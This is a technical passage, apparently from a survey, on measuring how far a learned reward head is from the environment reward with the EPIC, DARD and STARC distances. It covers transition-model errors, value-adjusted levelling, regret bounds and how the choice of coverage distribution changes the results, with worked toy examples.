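Using the simulator for the environment reward and the agent's dynamics for the head would avoid decoding, but the resulting distance would depend on both the head and the dynamics. Shaping would still cancel within each reward. However, if the rewards depend only on the state reached, each transformed reward is r(s') − E[r(S')], and the two models can give different averages for the same r, so a perfect head could have a positive distance. The result should therefore not be reported as the DARD distance of the head alone.

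### How model errors change the distance

Wulfe and colleagues first consider two rewards that are equivalent on all transitions, including impossible ones. The distance between them is zero under any transition model, because the shaping terms cancel no matter what the model predicts. Checking that the environment reward has zero distance from a shaped copy of itself therefore tests the code but not the transition model. A trained reward head is never exactly equivalent to the environment reward on all transitions.

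If two rewards differ only on impossible transitions, a model that predicts impossible states can make them look different. Suppose one of 16 predicted next states lies inside a wall, where the environment reward is 0 and the head outputs 8. The head's average over next states is then too high by 0.5, but only near walls, so the error lowers the correlation. DARD's last term includes impossible transitions even under the true model, as Nyanhongo and colleagues also point out, so Wulfe and colleagues overstate DARD's accuracy when they write that the true model would give the correct result here.

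The opposite error, in which the model never produces a possible transition, is more dangerous because DARD can miss a difference between the rewards on that transition. Wulfe and colleagues give the example of a driving model that never predicts collisions because they are rare in its training data. Two rewards that differ only in how they treat collisions may then have a distance of zero. If the recorded transitions include collisions, the difference still shows up, because the term R(s, a, s') uses the recorded next state.

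Squared-error training makes this omission likely. Wang and colleagues show that the best predictor under this loss outputs the mean next latent, and that the loss doesn't determine the shape of the distribution around the mean. The same holds for a model of real states. Suppose a car keeps moving at 10 metres per second with probability 0.99 and stops in a collision with probability 0.01. The best single prediction is 9.9 metres per second, which a reward that penalises sudden stops would not penalise. A model that samples next states can produce the collision, but only about once in 100 draws, so DARD needs enough draws per action to include some collisions.

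Model errors can also lower the distance without hiding any particular event. Suppose again that the two rewards depend only on the state reached, and that the head is nearly correct. If the model misplaces the next states, the average E[r(S')] shifts by about the same amount for both rewards. This adds nearly the same noise to both transformed rewards, which raises their correlation.

Let δ be the standard deviation of the environment's transformed reward under the true model, ε that of the head's independent error, and β that of the shared shift. If the three are uncorrelated, the correlation is

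ρ = √((δ² + β²) / (δ² + β² + ε²)).

With δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.02, as in the previous section's short-time-step example, the distance is 0.19 for β = 0 and 0.14 for β = 0.05, although the head is the same. A noisy transition model can therefore make a good head look even better by lowering its distance.

### Results with learned models

Wulfe and colleagues repeated their DARD measurements with learned transition models and called this version DARD-L. For Bouncing Balls, a network predicted each ball's change in position from its velocity and, for the ball the agent controls, the action. For Reacher, a network predicted the change in the whole state from the state and action. Both networks were small and were trained with squared error on data from random actions.

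The table gives the distances from the environment reward for the three learned rewards, with random coverage first and expert coverage second.

| Environment | Reward | DARD | DARD-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing Balls | Regression, shuffled | 0.012 / 0.010 | 0.012 / 0.010 |
| | Regression | 0.028 / 0.013 | 0.029 / 0.013 |
| | Preferences | 0.110 / 0.060 | 0.108 / 0.059 |
| Reacher | Regression, shuffled | 0.031 / 0.130 | 0.030 / 0.100 |
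| | Regression | 0.050 / 0.184 | 0.047 / 0.143 |
| | Preferences | 0.064 / 0.251 | 0.063 / 0.210 |

In Bouncing Balls and in Reacher with random coverage, the learned models changed the distances by at most about 0.003. Wulfe and colleagues attribute this to the small state spaces, to rewards that were mostly insensitive to small state errors, and to DARD predicting only one step at a time, so errors don't accumulate. The constant-velocity reference model for Bouncing Balls was also approximate, since the other balls received small random accelerations.

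With expert coverage in Reacher, all three distances fell. The regression model's distance fell from 0.184 to 0.143, or about three and a half standard errors if the two estimates are independent.

An expert policy keeps the tip of the arm close to the target, so the reward depends mostly on whether the tip is within the goal range. A small prediction error can move the tip into or out of that range. Squared error gives little weight to distances near zero, and the learned model predicted next states that were too far from the target on average. Many were clearly outside the goal range, where the learned rewards were more accurate because shaping made up most of the reward. The predictions therefore underrepresented the states on which the rewards disagreed most, as in the collision example.

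The evidence for this explanation is that the predicted distances were consistently larger than the true ones on the 200 transitions where the two models' transformed rewards differed most. Selecting those transitions makes sense for finding the cause, but it exaggerates the model's typical error. Training the model on random actions, which rarely hold the arm near the target, may also have contributed. So may the shared noise derived above, which also lowers the distance.

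The order of the three rewards stayed the same, so the learned model would have been good enough to choose between them. But it would have been misleading for a claim about one head, because a reader couldn't tell from 0.143 that the simulator would have given 0.184.

These experiments provide little evidence about the effect of impossible predictions. The feasibility control, which outputs noise on impossible transitions, had a DARD-L distance of exactly 0. A learned model rarely predicts a next state exactly, so the control must have counted slightly wrong predictions as feasible, a tolerance that a real reward head does not have.

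### Errors that the agent's networks share

Another problem with a latent agent's own dynamics is that they can be coupled to the reward predictor. Timor and colleagues note that work on Dreamer-type agents treats the two as one object. In Koopman Dreamer, for example, Li and colleagues train the encoder, dynamics and reward head on a single sum of losses.

One term in that sum compares predicted latents with encoded ones. If the encoder discards a detail, the dynamics model can match the encoder's output perfectly without predicting that detail, and the reward head can't respond to it. A reconstruction loss discourages the encoder from discarding details, but only weakly when a detail covers just a few pixels. The loss links the reward head and the dynamics less closely in Dreamer 4, because Hafner and colleagues add the head only after training the dynamics. However, all its networks learn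 from the same recordings, so none of them can learn from an event that the recordings lack.

Suppose a delivery robot works at two junctions. At both, turning left delivers a parcel for a reward of 1, and turning right leads to an empty bay for a reward of 0. Going straight at the first junction shatters a glass door, for a reward of −10, but at the second it leads through an open doorway to an express customer, for a reward of 2.

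The training recordings contain every move except going straight at the first junction. The encoder has never received an image of broken glass and gives it the same latent as the express customer. The dynamics model predicts that same latent for going straight at either junction, and the head outputs 2 for it.

Both rewards depend only on the state reached, so DARD subtracts the average reward over the three actions. At the first junction, that average is (1 + 0 − 10)/3 = −3 for the environment reward and (1 + 0 + 2)/3 = 1 for the reward head. At the second junction, the average is 1 for both rewards. The transformed rewards of the five recorded moves are as follows.

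| Recorded move | Environment reward, simulator | Head, simulator | Both rewards, agent's dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| First junction, left | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| First junction, right | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| Second junction, left | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second junction, right | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Second junction, straight | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With equal weight on the five moves, the correlation under the simulator is 0.06 and the DARD distance is 0.69, close to the value for unrelated rewards. Under the agent's dynamics, the latent for going straight at the first junction decodes to the express customer, for which the environment reward is 2. The head also outputs 2, so the distance is 0, even though a policy trained on this head drives into the glass.

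A transition model with separate weights protects against errors caused by details that the encoder discards. But it would probably make the same mistake about the glass door if it learned from the same recordings, because they contain no evidence of the door. Only a model trained on different data, such as recordings that include a crash, could reveal the error.

### Uses for the agent's own dynamics

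The agent's dynamics are the right choice for testing the head on the latents that the planner uses. In both runs, the environment reward takes the simulator's next states. The head takes the encodings of those states in one run and the imagined latents in the other. If the distance is 0.05 with encoded latents and 0.30 with imagined ones, most of the disagreement comes from the dynamics.

This covers only the first imagined step, but Li and colleagues train their policies on imagined rollouts of 15 steps. Starting the comparison several steps into a paired rollout would test later latents.

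The agent's dynamics are also enough to compare two versions of a head. Wulfe and colleagues suggest checking a retrained reward against an earlier version that has worked well. If the encoder and dynamics are frozen, both heads can be evaluated on the same imagined latents, and the comparison needs neither a decoder nor the environment reward. A small distance means that the head has changed little, but the comparison doesn't detect errors that both versions share.

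### How accurate one-step predictions are

Published errors for Dreamer-type agents usually cover long rollouts, which overstate the one-step error that matters for DARD. *Tape* (2026), a benchmark of cellular automata (rows or grids of cells that change by a fixed rule), reports both. A DreamerV3-style model had a one-step prediction error of 0.12 on familiar rules and 0.15 on new ones. By 16 steps, the rollout error was about four times as high.

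Even a perfectly fitted model can have a large one-step error if the environment is random. Wang and colleagues simulated a quantity whose next value is 0.9 times the current one plus random noise with variance 1. Their model learned a coefficient of 0.9001, but its squared error was 0.998 after one step and 5.10 after 16. Nearly all of this error came from the noise, so a one-step error is informative only when compared with the environment's randomness. For DARD, the one-step error should also be small compared with the differences between the next states that different actions produce.

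More data may not help the transition model much. In a synthetic control task, Timor and colleagues found that ten times as much data reduced a reward model's squared error by a factor of about 9, but a dynamics model's by a factor of only about 1.3. They caution that the rates depend on the task and the networks. If the reward head is already accurate, the transition model could therefore be the less reliable part of the measurement.

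Low one-step error does not guarantee good planning either, so a model can be good enough for DARD and still work poorly for planning. In *Predictive but Not Plannable*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced one-step training of a latent world model with multi-step training, and also trained it to judge which states are reachable in a given number of steps. Success on a navigation task called Wall rose from 52.8% to 83.6%, but this result doesn't show how much each change contributed.

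### Comparing two models

Since a single distance doesn't reveal errors in the transition model, it makes sense to compute DARD under two models. The simulator and a separately trained model are a good pair. Without a simulator, one can use two models trained on different data, or a separately trained model and the agent's own dynamics with a decoder. The procedure is:

1. Fix the recorded transitions, the actions, the encoder and the head, so that only the transition model changes.
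2. Compute both distances, and repeat with new samples to estimate the sampling error.
3. If the distances differ by more than that error, list the transitions whose transformed rewards differ most between the models.
4. Inspect the predicted next states for these transitions, and look for missing events, impossible states or a consistent shift.

The head is the same in both runs, so any difference between the two distances comes from the transition models. A lower distance under a learned model often means that the model leaves out states on which the rewards differ, as in Reacher. A higher distance often means that the model produces states on which the head is unreliable. The inspection in step 4 is needed to confirm either explanation. If one of the two models is the simulator, the distance computed with it is the one to report for the head. Otherwise, both distances should be reported.

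Agreement is weaker evidence because both models can have the same gap. In the junction example, the agent's dynamics and a second model trained on the same recordings would probably both give a distance of 0.

Another check is to give the model each recorded state and action, compute the environment reward on the predicted next state, and compare it with the recorded reward. In Reacher, this should have shown that too few predictions fell inside the goal range. For a driving model, it shows how many of the recorded collisions the model reproduces. It takes only one prediction per transition, but it can't test actions that are absent from the recordings, such as driving straight into the glass door.

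## Computing a STARC distance

STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) distances ignore potential shaping and S'-redistribution, so they do not penalise a head for predicting the expected reward from a latent and an action.

### The three steps

Skalse and colleagues build every STARC distance in the same order.

1. **Canonicalise.** Apply a linear function c that changes a reward R only by shaping and S'-redistribution, and that gives two rewards the same result exactly when they differ only in these ways.
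2. **Normalise.** Divide c(R) by its size n(c(R)), where n is a norm, such as the root of the sum of squares (the L2 norm). This removes positive scaling. If c(R) is zero everywhere, leave it as it is.
3. **Measure.** Take the distance between the two normalised rewards, using a norm or any metric that stays within constant factors of one.

Using the L2 norm in the last two steps and multiplying the result by ½ gives a distance between 0 and 1. This equals the Pearson distance if the norm weights transitions by the coverage distribution and both canonical rewards have mean zero. Subtracting the mean is always allowed in an endless task, because a constant offset is a form of shaping.

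In an endless task, the canonical reward of a constant head is zero. A correlation would be undefined, but the rule for zero rewards puts the head at a distance of ½ × 1 = 0.5 from any reward that distinguishes between policies. That distance is less than the 0.71 for an unrelated head, even though a policy trained on a constant head learns nothing.

### Value-Adjusted Levelling

The most practical canonicalisation is Value-Adjusted Levelling (VAL). It uses a fixed policy π and its value function V, where V(s) is the expected discounted reward from following π from state s onwards. For a reward R,

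c(R)(s, a, s') = E[R(s, a, S') + γV(S') − V(s)],

where S' is a random next state that the environment produces after action a in s. V is computed from R itself, so each reward has its own value function. The policy, however, must be the same for all rewards, as Skalse and colleagues stress.

To see that shaping cancels, add γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to R. The shaping terms along a trajectory from s sum to −Φ(s), as the first section showed, so the new value function is V(s) − Φ(s). The three terms inside the average change as follows:

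- R(s, a, S') changes by γΦ(S') − Φ(s)
- γV(S') changes by −γΦ(S')
- −V(s) changes by +Φ(s)

The changes sum to zero. S'-redistribution also leaves c(R) unchanged, because both V and the average depend only on the expected reward of each state and action. Conversely, shaping R with potential V and then applying an S'-redistribution gives c(R). Two rewards with the same canonical form are therefore both equivalent to that form, and so to each other.

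VAL computes exactly the advantage of each action, which *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* defines as the expected return from taking the action and then following π, minus the expected return from following π straight away. The distance between two rewards is small if, under both, each action is better or worse than following π by a similar amount.

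In the two-room environment with γ = 0.9, let π choose each move with equal probability. The environment reward then has V = 5 in both rooms. Suppose a head gives 1 for entering B from A but omits the reward for staying in B.

| | A→A | A→B | B→A | B→B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment reward | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Reward head | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Environment reward after VAL | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
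| Reward head after VAL | −0.275 | 0.275 | 0.225 | −0.225 |

With equal weight on the four transitions, the raw Pearson distance is 0.46 and the STARC distance is 0.67. VAL shows that leaving B has a positive advantage under this head, because the agent can then enter it again. This is not visible in the raw rewards. A policy trained on the head switches rooms at every step and has a return of 5.26 under the environment reward, out of a possible 10.

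### Why this suits reward heads

A perfect MuZero-type head differs from the environment reward only by S'-redistribution, so its STARC distance is 0 in any environment. In the 10 × 10 grid, its EPIC distance was 0.34 and its DARD distance was 0.16. Replacing the environment reward with its expected value corrected those two distances, but they were then no longer exactly invariant to shaping. VAL handles S'-redistribution correctly and is also exactly invariant to shaping.

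STARC also gives correct results for two other earlier examples. In the slot machine, where the faulty head had an EPIC distance of 0.00005, VAL averages out the uncontrollable ±100. This leaves ±0.005 for the two hands, with opposite signs in the two rewards, so the STARC distance is 1. In the throwing game, where DARD gave a distance of 0 to a head that punished hits, the value function carries the reward for a hit back to the throw. The STARC distance is about 0.99 with equal weight on all possible transitions.

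VAL also needs the head's output only on transitions that occur, which is a particular advantage for recurrent heads.

### The procedure for a latent head

No published procedure covers this case, but one follows from the definition and from the sampling method that Skalse and colleagues describe for large environments.

1. Freeze the encoder, the memory update and the head, and fix a policy π that gives every action some probability. A uniformly random policy is the usual choice.
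2. Run π in the real environment and record the observations, actions and environment rewards.
3. Encode the recorded sequence, and record the head's output for each transition in the units that the agent uses.
4. Fit two value functions on these transitions, one for the environment reward and one for the head's outputs. Each learns to predict r + γV(s') from s.
5. For each state and action in the comparison, sample next states from the environment and average r + γV(S') − V(s), separately for each reward.
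6. Subtract the mean from both lists of averages and compute their Pearson distance.

The best input to the head's value function is the real environment state, together with the agent's memory if the latent depends on history. The latent alone is not enough because two states that share a latent can lead to different next states, and so to different future outputs from the head.

States where an episode really ends should have a value of 0, consistent with shaping, whose potential must also be 0 there. If a recording stops because of a time limit, its last state should keep its estimated value, since the task would have continued.

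**Averaging over next states.** A single next state is enough in a deterministic environment, but in a stochastic one it removes shaping and leaves S'-redistribution in place. For the slot machine, this would bring back the ±100 and a distance of 0.00005. Even averaging over many next states could fail there, because it takes about 400 million draws to shrink the noise to the size of the 0.005 signal. Real tasks are rarely this extreme, but the number of draws should still depend on how much of the reward is due to chance.

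If the environment cannot be reset to a chosen state, a regression network can estimate the average over next states that VAL requires. The network takes s and a as inputs and learns to predict r + γV(s') − V(s) from the recorded transitions. With squared error, its best prediction is that average.

*Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends distance metrics for offline evaluation when a dataset contains the true rewards. STARC suits this case better than EPIC because it can be computed from recorded rewards, without the reward code. It also doesn't need an explicit transition model, since samples of the environment's transitions are enough.

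VAL works for any fixed policy, so the natural choice for π is the policy that produced the recording. That policy has to vary its actions within a given state. If it always takes the same action there, that action has zero advantage and the log contains no others, so both canonical rewards are zero throughout the log. Recordings of an expert who rarely deviates come close to this case, and a distance computed from them would be mostly estimation error.

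### Upper and lower bounds on regret

Skalse and colleagues call a distance *sound* if a small value guarantees low regret. Write J for the return under the environment reward R and Ĵ for the return under the head R̂. Soundness means that there is a constant U, the same for all rewards, such that whenever Ĵ(π₂) ≥ Ĵ(π₁),

J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≤ U · (max J − min J) · d(R, R̂).

The left side is the loss from switching from π₁ to π₂ when the head scores π₂ at least as high. The bound scales with the range of achievable returns, so it limits the loss as a fraction of that range. It holds for every such pair of policies, including optimal ones.

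The proof first shows that any policy's returns under the two normalised rewards differ by at most a constant times d. If the rewards rank two policies in opposite orders, choosing the wrong policy therefore loses at most twice that amount. Undoing the normalisation multiplies this loss by n(c(R)), which is at most a constant times the range of returns. This last step depends on removing S'-redistribution, which EPIC does not do. In the slot machine, EPIC's canonical reward is still about 100 in size when the range of returns is tiny.

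A distance is *complete* if a large value guarantees that something can go wrong. There must be a constant L > 0 such that, for any two rewards, some pair of policies with Ĵ(π₂) ≥ Ĵ(π₁) has

J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≥ L · (max J − min J) · d(R, R̂).

All STARC distances are sound and complete for finite environments. Any two distances with both properties are equivalent, meaning that each lies between fixed multiples of the other.

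**The geometric picture.** A policy's return is linear in the discounted frequencies of its transitions, so each policy can be represented as a point with these frequencies as coordinates, and a reward as a direction in which returns increase. The points for all policies fill a polytope (a solid with flat faces) of |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions. The part of a reward perpendicular to this polytope consists of shaping and S'-redistribution, and it doesn't affect how the reward ranks policies.

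After projection onto the solid, only the angle θ between the two rewards remains. If θ is zero, they rank all points the same way. Otherwise, the head's return is constant along some line through the solid, while the environment's return changes along it in proportion to sin θ. The lower bound is based on this idea.

In the two-room environment, a reward has eight values, one for each combination of state, action and next state, but only two dimensions affect the ranking. Under VAL, these are the advantages of choosing B when in A and when in B. The environment reward is (0.5, 0.5) in these coordinates and the faulty head is (0.275, −0.225). The angle between them is 84°, so half the distance between the normalised vectors is sin 42° = 0.67, as before.

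The same formula gives a distance of sin 45° ≈ 0.71 for orthogonal rewards. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* gives 0.5 for this case, which does not match its own definition. It also notes that almost all pairs of rewards are close to orthogonal, so a head with random outputs would score roughly 0.71.

VAL's coordinates distort the angles somewhat. The version that preserves them chooses the reward with the smallest L2 norm among all equivalent rewards. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adopts it as the standard STARC distance for theoretical work, but Skalse and colleagues left it out of their experiments because it required too much computation.

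The choice of π can change a STARC distance. If π chooses room B with probability 0.9 instead of 0.5, the faulty head's distance rises from 0.67 to 0.85, even though the rewards and the weights on the four transitions stay the same. Both values are correct STARC distances. Equivalent rewards have a distance of 0 under any π, but other distances are comparable only if they use the same π, so a report has to state the policy.

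The constants are also rarely small. The regret bound derived for EPIC, 4Kσ · D/(1 − γ), holds for VAL too if σ is the standard deviation of the environment's advantages and K again limits how much more often a policy produces a transition than the coverage distribution does. In the two rooms K = 4 and σ = 0.5, so the regret is at most 80D. The range of returns is 10, so the bound is informative only for distances below 0.125. K grows with the number of transitions, so for a large environment soundness is better understood as a guarantee that regret goes to zero as the distance does than as a usable bound on regret.

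### Where the guarantees stop

The theorems assume finitely many states and actions, and a state that contains everything relevant to the future. Adding the agent's memory to the state breaks the first assumption in practice. Shaping still cancels, because that requires only a bounded potential and the sum along a trajectory. However, the theorems do not establish completeness or the existence of a single constant U for that setting.

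A STARC distance is also specific to one environment and one discount factor. Skalse and colleagues do not consider this a serious limitation, because one can sample transitions from whichever environment the agent will face. This is reasonable for a reward head, but a distance measured in one environment provides no guarantee in another.

The lower bound concerns the worst pair of policies, which training may never visit. A head could have a large distance because it misjudges different ways of walking into a wall, even if every policy the agent considers avoids the wall. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of regret is strict, and suggest that a weaker one might allow more permissive distances. A large STARC distance proves that the head could mislead some optimiser, but whether it misleads this agent depends on the policies the agent tries.

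### Tests in random environments

Skalse and colleagues tested 223 combinations of canonicalisation, norm and metric in randomly generated environments with 32 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.95. Transitions were sparse, with about five possible next states for each state and action. The rewards were also random, and many had added shaping, scaling or offsets. Two independent random rewards are nearly always unrelated, so the researchers also moved from one reward of each pair to the other in 16 steps, which produced close pairs as well as distant ones. This gave the 49,152 comparisons already mentioned, from 192 environments.

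The table shows how well each distance correlated with regret. The regret for each comparison is the return lost by using one reward's optimal policy under the other reward, as a share of the range of returns, averaged over both directions. The weighted columns weight each transition by its probability, so impossible transitions don't affect the distance.

| Canonicalisation | L2 | L2, weighted | L1, weighted |
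|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.618 | 0.615 | 0.598 |
| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.823 | 0.830 |
| DARD | 0.782 | 0.831 | 0.835 |
| VAL without averaging over next states | 0.782 | 0.845 | 0.867 |
| VAL | 0.856 | 0.856 | 0.873 |

The L1 norm adds up absolute values instead of squares. Skalse and colleagues emphasise the L2 column, where VAL leads EPIC by 0.078. Excluding impossible transitions, as one normally would when computing EPIC or DARD for a reward head, cuts that lead by more than half, to 0.033, and leaves VAL 0.025 ahead of DARD. Nyanhongo and colleagues call the improvement marginal, which is fair for the weighted figures.

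The rows for VAL with and without averaging are also close in the weighted columns, so removing S'-redistribution contributed little here. But both rewards in every pair depended on the next state. The experiment included no MuZero-type rewards, for which averaging matters most, so it does not test the main reason for preferring STARC for reward heads of that type.

Normalisation mattered far more than the choice between these distances. Without it, VAL's correlation under the L2 norm fell to 0.146 because the random scaling of the rewards dominated the result.

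### The estimation bias in Reacher

Value functions can be computed exactly in environments with 32 states. Skalse and colleagues also tried VAL in Reacher, the simulated robot arm, which has an 11-dimensional state and a 2-dimensional action. There, a neural network has to estimate the value functions. They used a uniformly random policy and compared the environment reward with four others: a shaped copy, a version with a second and less important target, a random linear function, and the negative of the environment reward.

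The distances omit the factor of ½, so they range from 0 to 2, and unrelated rewards are 1.41 apart. The correlation in the last column is 1 − d²/2, where d is the estimated distance.

| Compared with the environment reward | True distance | Estimated distance | Implied correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaped copy | 0 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Second target | not known, expected to be small | 1.26 | 0.21 |
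| Random | expected to be near 1.41 | 1.38 | 0.05 |
| Negative | 2 | 1.71 | −0.46 |

The order is as expected, but the shaped copy has an estimated distance of 0.45 on the halved scale. It should be 0, because the shaped copy is equivalent to the environment reward. A perfect reward head measured this way could look seriously wrong.

Independent noise in two lists pulls their correlation towards zero and so moves every distance towards 1.41, raising it for similar rewards and lowering it for opposed ones. This explains the errors in the estimates better than Skalse and colleagues' suggestion that the estimates are too large because the calculation adds up absolute values, which turns all noise into positive distance. Their suggestion can't be the whole explanation, because the estimate for the negative reward is too small. If both lists were equally noisy, the correlation of −0.46 for the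 negative reward would mean that noise made up more than half of the variance in each.

The noise comes from the value functions. If the fitted value of each state is off by e(s), the canonical reward is off by γE[e(S')] − e(s). This error is shaping with potential e, so it doesn't change the policy ordering, but it differs for each reward and so doesn't cancel. At Reacher's discount of 0.99, a steady reward of 1 per step has a value of 100, so a 1% error in that value is as large as the reward. The advantage of a single action in a short time step is often smaller than the reward.

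The bias is harmless for ranking rewards only if it affects all of them about equally. The implied correlations shrank to 0.60 in one case and 0.46 in the other, so the bias could easily reverse the ranking of two heads of similar quality.

**Reducing the noise.** The obvious way to reduce the noise is to train the value networks for longer. *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* (2025) found that a simple policy-gradient algorithm performed better on robot-control tasks as its value network received more update steps, up to about 50, when the network estimated the true returns accurately. Rescaling both rewards to a similar size before fitting may also help, and it cannot change the true distance.

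Making the two sets of errors cancel is more effective. With a simulator that can be reset, one can estimate V at each state by averaging the returns of several rollouts of π, and use the same rollouts for both rewards. Shaping then changes every estimated value by −Φ(s), apart from a remainder that shrinks as γᵀ with the rollout length T. The shaped copy would have a distance of almost 0 and the negative reward a distance of exactly 2, however noisy the returns were. But at γ = 0.99, bringing γᵀ below 1% takes about 460 steps per rollout. For 1,000 transitions in a deterministic environment, 100 rollouts from each end of every transition would take 92 million simulator steps.

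A compromise that takes less compute is to freeze a network's internal features and fit two linear outputs on them by least squares, one for each reward, using the same transitions. The fitted values are then linear in the reward. A sign change cancels exactly, and so does any shaping whose potential the features can represent.

### Is value estimation too expensive?

Nyanhongo and colleagues object that STARC gives up the main benefit of comparing rewards directly, which is avoiding the need to train a policy. VAL requires value functions, and computing them is an iterative process that can be about as complex as learning a policy. They call this somewhat contradictory and restrict their own work to distances that, like EPIC and DARD, use only sampled averages.

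Evaluating a fixed policy is easier than finding a good one. In a finite environment, V solves the linear system V = r + γPV, where r is the expected reward under π in each state and P holds the transition probabilities under π. The matrix is the same for every reward, so solving the system for another head takes little computation. In a large environment, the agent doesn't have to explore, and its data don't change as the values improve. The same recording can be used to estimate both value functions, and reused for every later checkpoint of the head, whereas training a policy on each checkpoint would require new interaction.

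STARC still takes far more computation than EPIC. The Reacher results also suggest a stronger objection, that the estimated distance may be inaccurate. A large value could come from the reward head or from a badly fitted value function, which is the same kind of ambiguity that Gleave and colleagues criticised in tests that train a policy.

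## Choosing the coverage distribution

All three distances depend on the transitions used to compute them. Changing those transitions can move the same reward head's distance from 0 to 1.

### Two places where a distribution enters

All three methods use distributions in two steps. To compute the canonical form of each reward, EPIC averages over a state distribution D_S and an action distribution D_A, DARD averages over actions and a transition model's next states, and the VAL version of STARC averages over the behaviour of a fixed policy π. The final comparison then correlates the two canonical rewards over transitions from the coverage distribution D.

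D can change while D_S and D_A stay fixed, because D only sets the weight of each transition. D_S and D_A can also change while D stays fixed, because EPIC's proof that shaping cancels works for any choice of them, provided that S and S' have the same distribution. But both rewards must use the same D_S and D_A, or even a perfect head can have a positive distance.

For rewards that are not equivalent, D_S affects the distance even if D stays fixed. For example, the two-room head gives 1 for entering B from A but nothing for staying in B. If the head ignores the action, γ = 0.9 and D gives equal weight to the four possible transitions, its EPIC distance from the environment reward is 0.48 when D_S puts 10% of its weight on B, 0.67 at 50% and 0.85 at 90%.

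A concentrated D_S also gives some reward values more influence. In the 10 × 10 grid, one wrong reward for a jump into the goal has an effect of at most 0.0025 times the error. Putting 30% of D_S on the goal cell raises that limit to about 0.075 times the error. Gleave and colleagues therefore recommend broad distributions for D_S and D_A.

When D differs from independent draws from D_S and D_A, as it does for real trajectories, shaping still doesn't affect the EPIC distance, but the proof of EPIC's original regret bound no longer applies. If D omits a transition that one of the policies makes, the constant K is infinite and the bound places no limit on regret. STARC's guarantees similarly require some weight on every state and action. A state absent from both D_S and D has no effect on the EPIC distance.

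If both rewards depend only on the state reached, EPIC is a plain Pearson distance, so the inner averages don't matter. For a Dreamer-type head scored this way, the only distribution left to choose is D.

### What each source of data misses

Suppose a foraging robot can collect berries at a near patch for a reward of 1 or at a far patch for a reward of 3. The head predicts 1 for the near patch, −1 for the far patch and 0 elsewhere. A policy trained on this head goes only to the near patch, so it avoids the one state where the head is wrong. The table gives the EPIC distance for plausible shares of transitions into each patch.

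| Source of transitions | Near patch | Far patch | EPIC distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained agent | 20% | 0% | 0 |
| Replay data, mostly recent | 15% | 0.1% | 0.17 |
| Trained agent and random policy, pooled equally | 11% | 0.5% | 0.40 |
| Random policy | 2% | 1% | 0.77 |
| Expert | 0% | 20% | 1 |

When the reward head underestimates the reward in some states, the trained agent avoids them, so its data can miss the error indefinitely. The data are better at revealing overestimates, because the agent tends to visit those states, where the recorded reward is lower than the head's prediction.

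A planner also scores many transitions that the agent never carries out. Saving those candidates and replaying their actions in a simulator would test the far patch if the planner had scored transitions there, but would miss any transition the planner never scored.

Replay data, the stored experience on which the agent trains, come from many past policies, so they cover a broader range of behavior than data from a single policy. But the reward head has trained on these transitions and its error on them may be unusually low, so the comparison should use episodes held out from training. If the buffer discards old experience, it also loses the early mistakes that the agent has since learned to avoid.

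Random-policy data contain many mistakes but few states that take a long sequence of correct actions to reach. A random policy in Minecraft would almost never reach a diamond, so errors in the diamond reward would barely affect the distance. Expert data cover success well but contain few mistakes. If the experts never fall into lava, a head could reward falling in without affecting the distance.

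Mixing data from two policies covers more states than using either policy alone. Pooling their separate datasets adds no state that was missing from both, but switching between the policies within an episode can, because one policy can take the agent to a place from which the other explores.

### How much the choice matters in practice

Gleave and colleagues tested this in Point Maze with data from a random policy, an expert, and a mixture that switched between the two with probability 0.05 at each step. They compared the true reward with the regression and preference models described earlier, and with two rewards from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which learns a reward and a policy together from demonstrations. The fifth reward, Mirage, is deliberately misleading. It matches the true reward almost everywhere but is higher near a "mirage" state, on the far side of a wall,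 than at the goal.

| Reward | Random | Expert | Mixture | Return of trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

Policies trained on the true reward had a return of −5.2.

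For the four learned rewards, changing the coverage distribution changed the EPIC distance by less than a factor of two and left their order the same. Two baselines were much less stable: the Pearson distance between episode returns, and a method that searches for the smallest difference between one reward and any reward equivalent to the other. Under random data, the state-only AIRL reward was 22 times as far from the true reward as the preference model by the first baseline and 96 times by the second. Under expert data, these ratios fell to about 1.5 and 2, while EPIC's fell from 8 to 5.

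This stability did not hold for Mirage. It looked better than the regression model under random data, although policies trained on it did almost six times as badly. Only the mixture revealed the problem, because the expert often took the agent around the wall and the random policy then led it away from the goal. Pooling the random and expert datasets would not have worked, since the pool could not contain a larger share of mirage states than the random data did.

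Under random data, however, Mirage's 95% confidence interval ran from 0.003 to 0.035, while the learned rewards' intervals were within 1% of their means. A very wide relative interval suggests that the distance depends on a few rare transitions.

The AIRL results suggest that testing a reward only on the current policy's data can be misleading. The policies AIRL trained alongside its rewards had returns of about −5, close to the expert level, but new policies trained on the finished rewards had returns of −27 or worse. Gleave and colleagues infer that the rewards were reasonable on transitions from the original policies but not on those from a policy starting from scratch.

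In most of these comparisons, D_S and D_A came from the same data as D, so the canonicalization and coverage distributions changed together. Another test nearly isolates the effect of coverage by drawing states, actions and next states independently from the random policy's data. This leaves the canonical form about the same but makes most of the compared transitions impossible. The regression model's distance rose from 0.036 to 0.128 and the preference model's from 0.069 to 0.147, while the AIRL distances barely changed. Impossible transitions in D can therefore make good rewards look several times worse.

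Unsuitable coverage can also change how EPIC ranks reward models. When Gleave and colleagues confined the random policy to a small square without the goal, the regression model's distance rose to 0.705, well above the preference model's 0.463. They say that the ranking changed under only one of their four unsuitable distributions, but in their figures the two AIRL rewards also swap places when the data come from a policy that heads for the corner opposite the goal.

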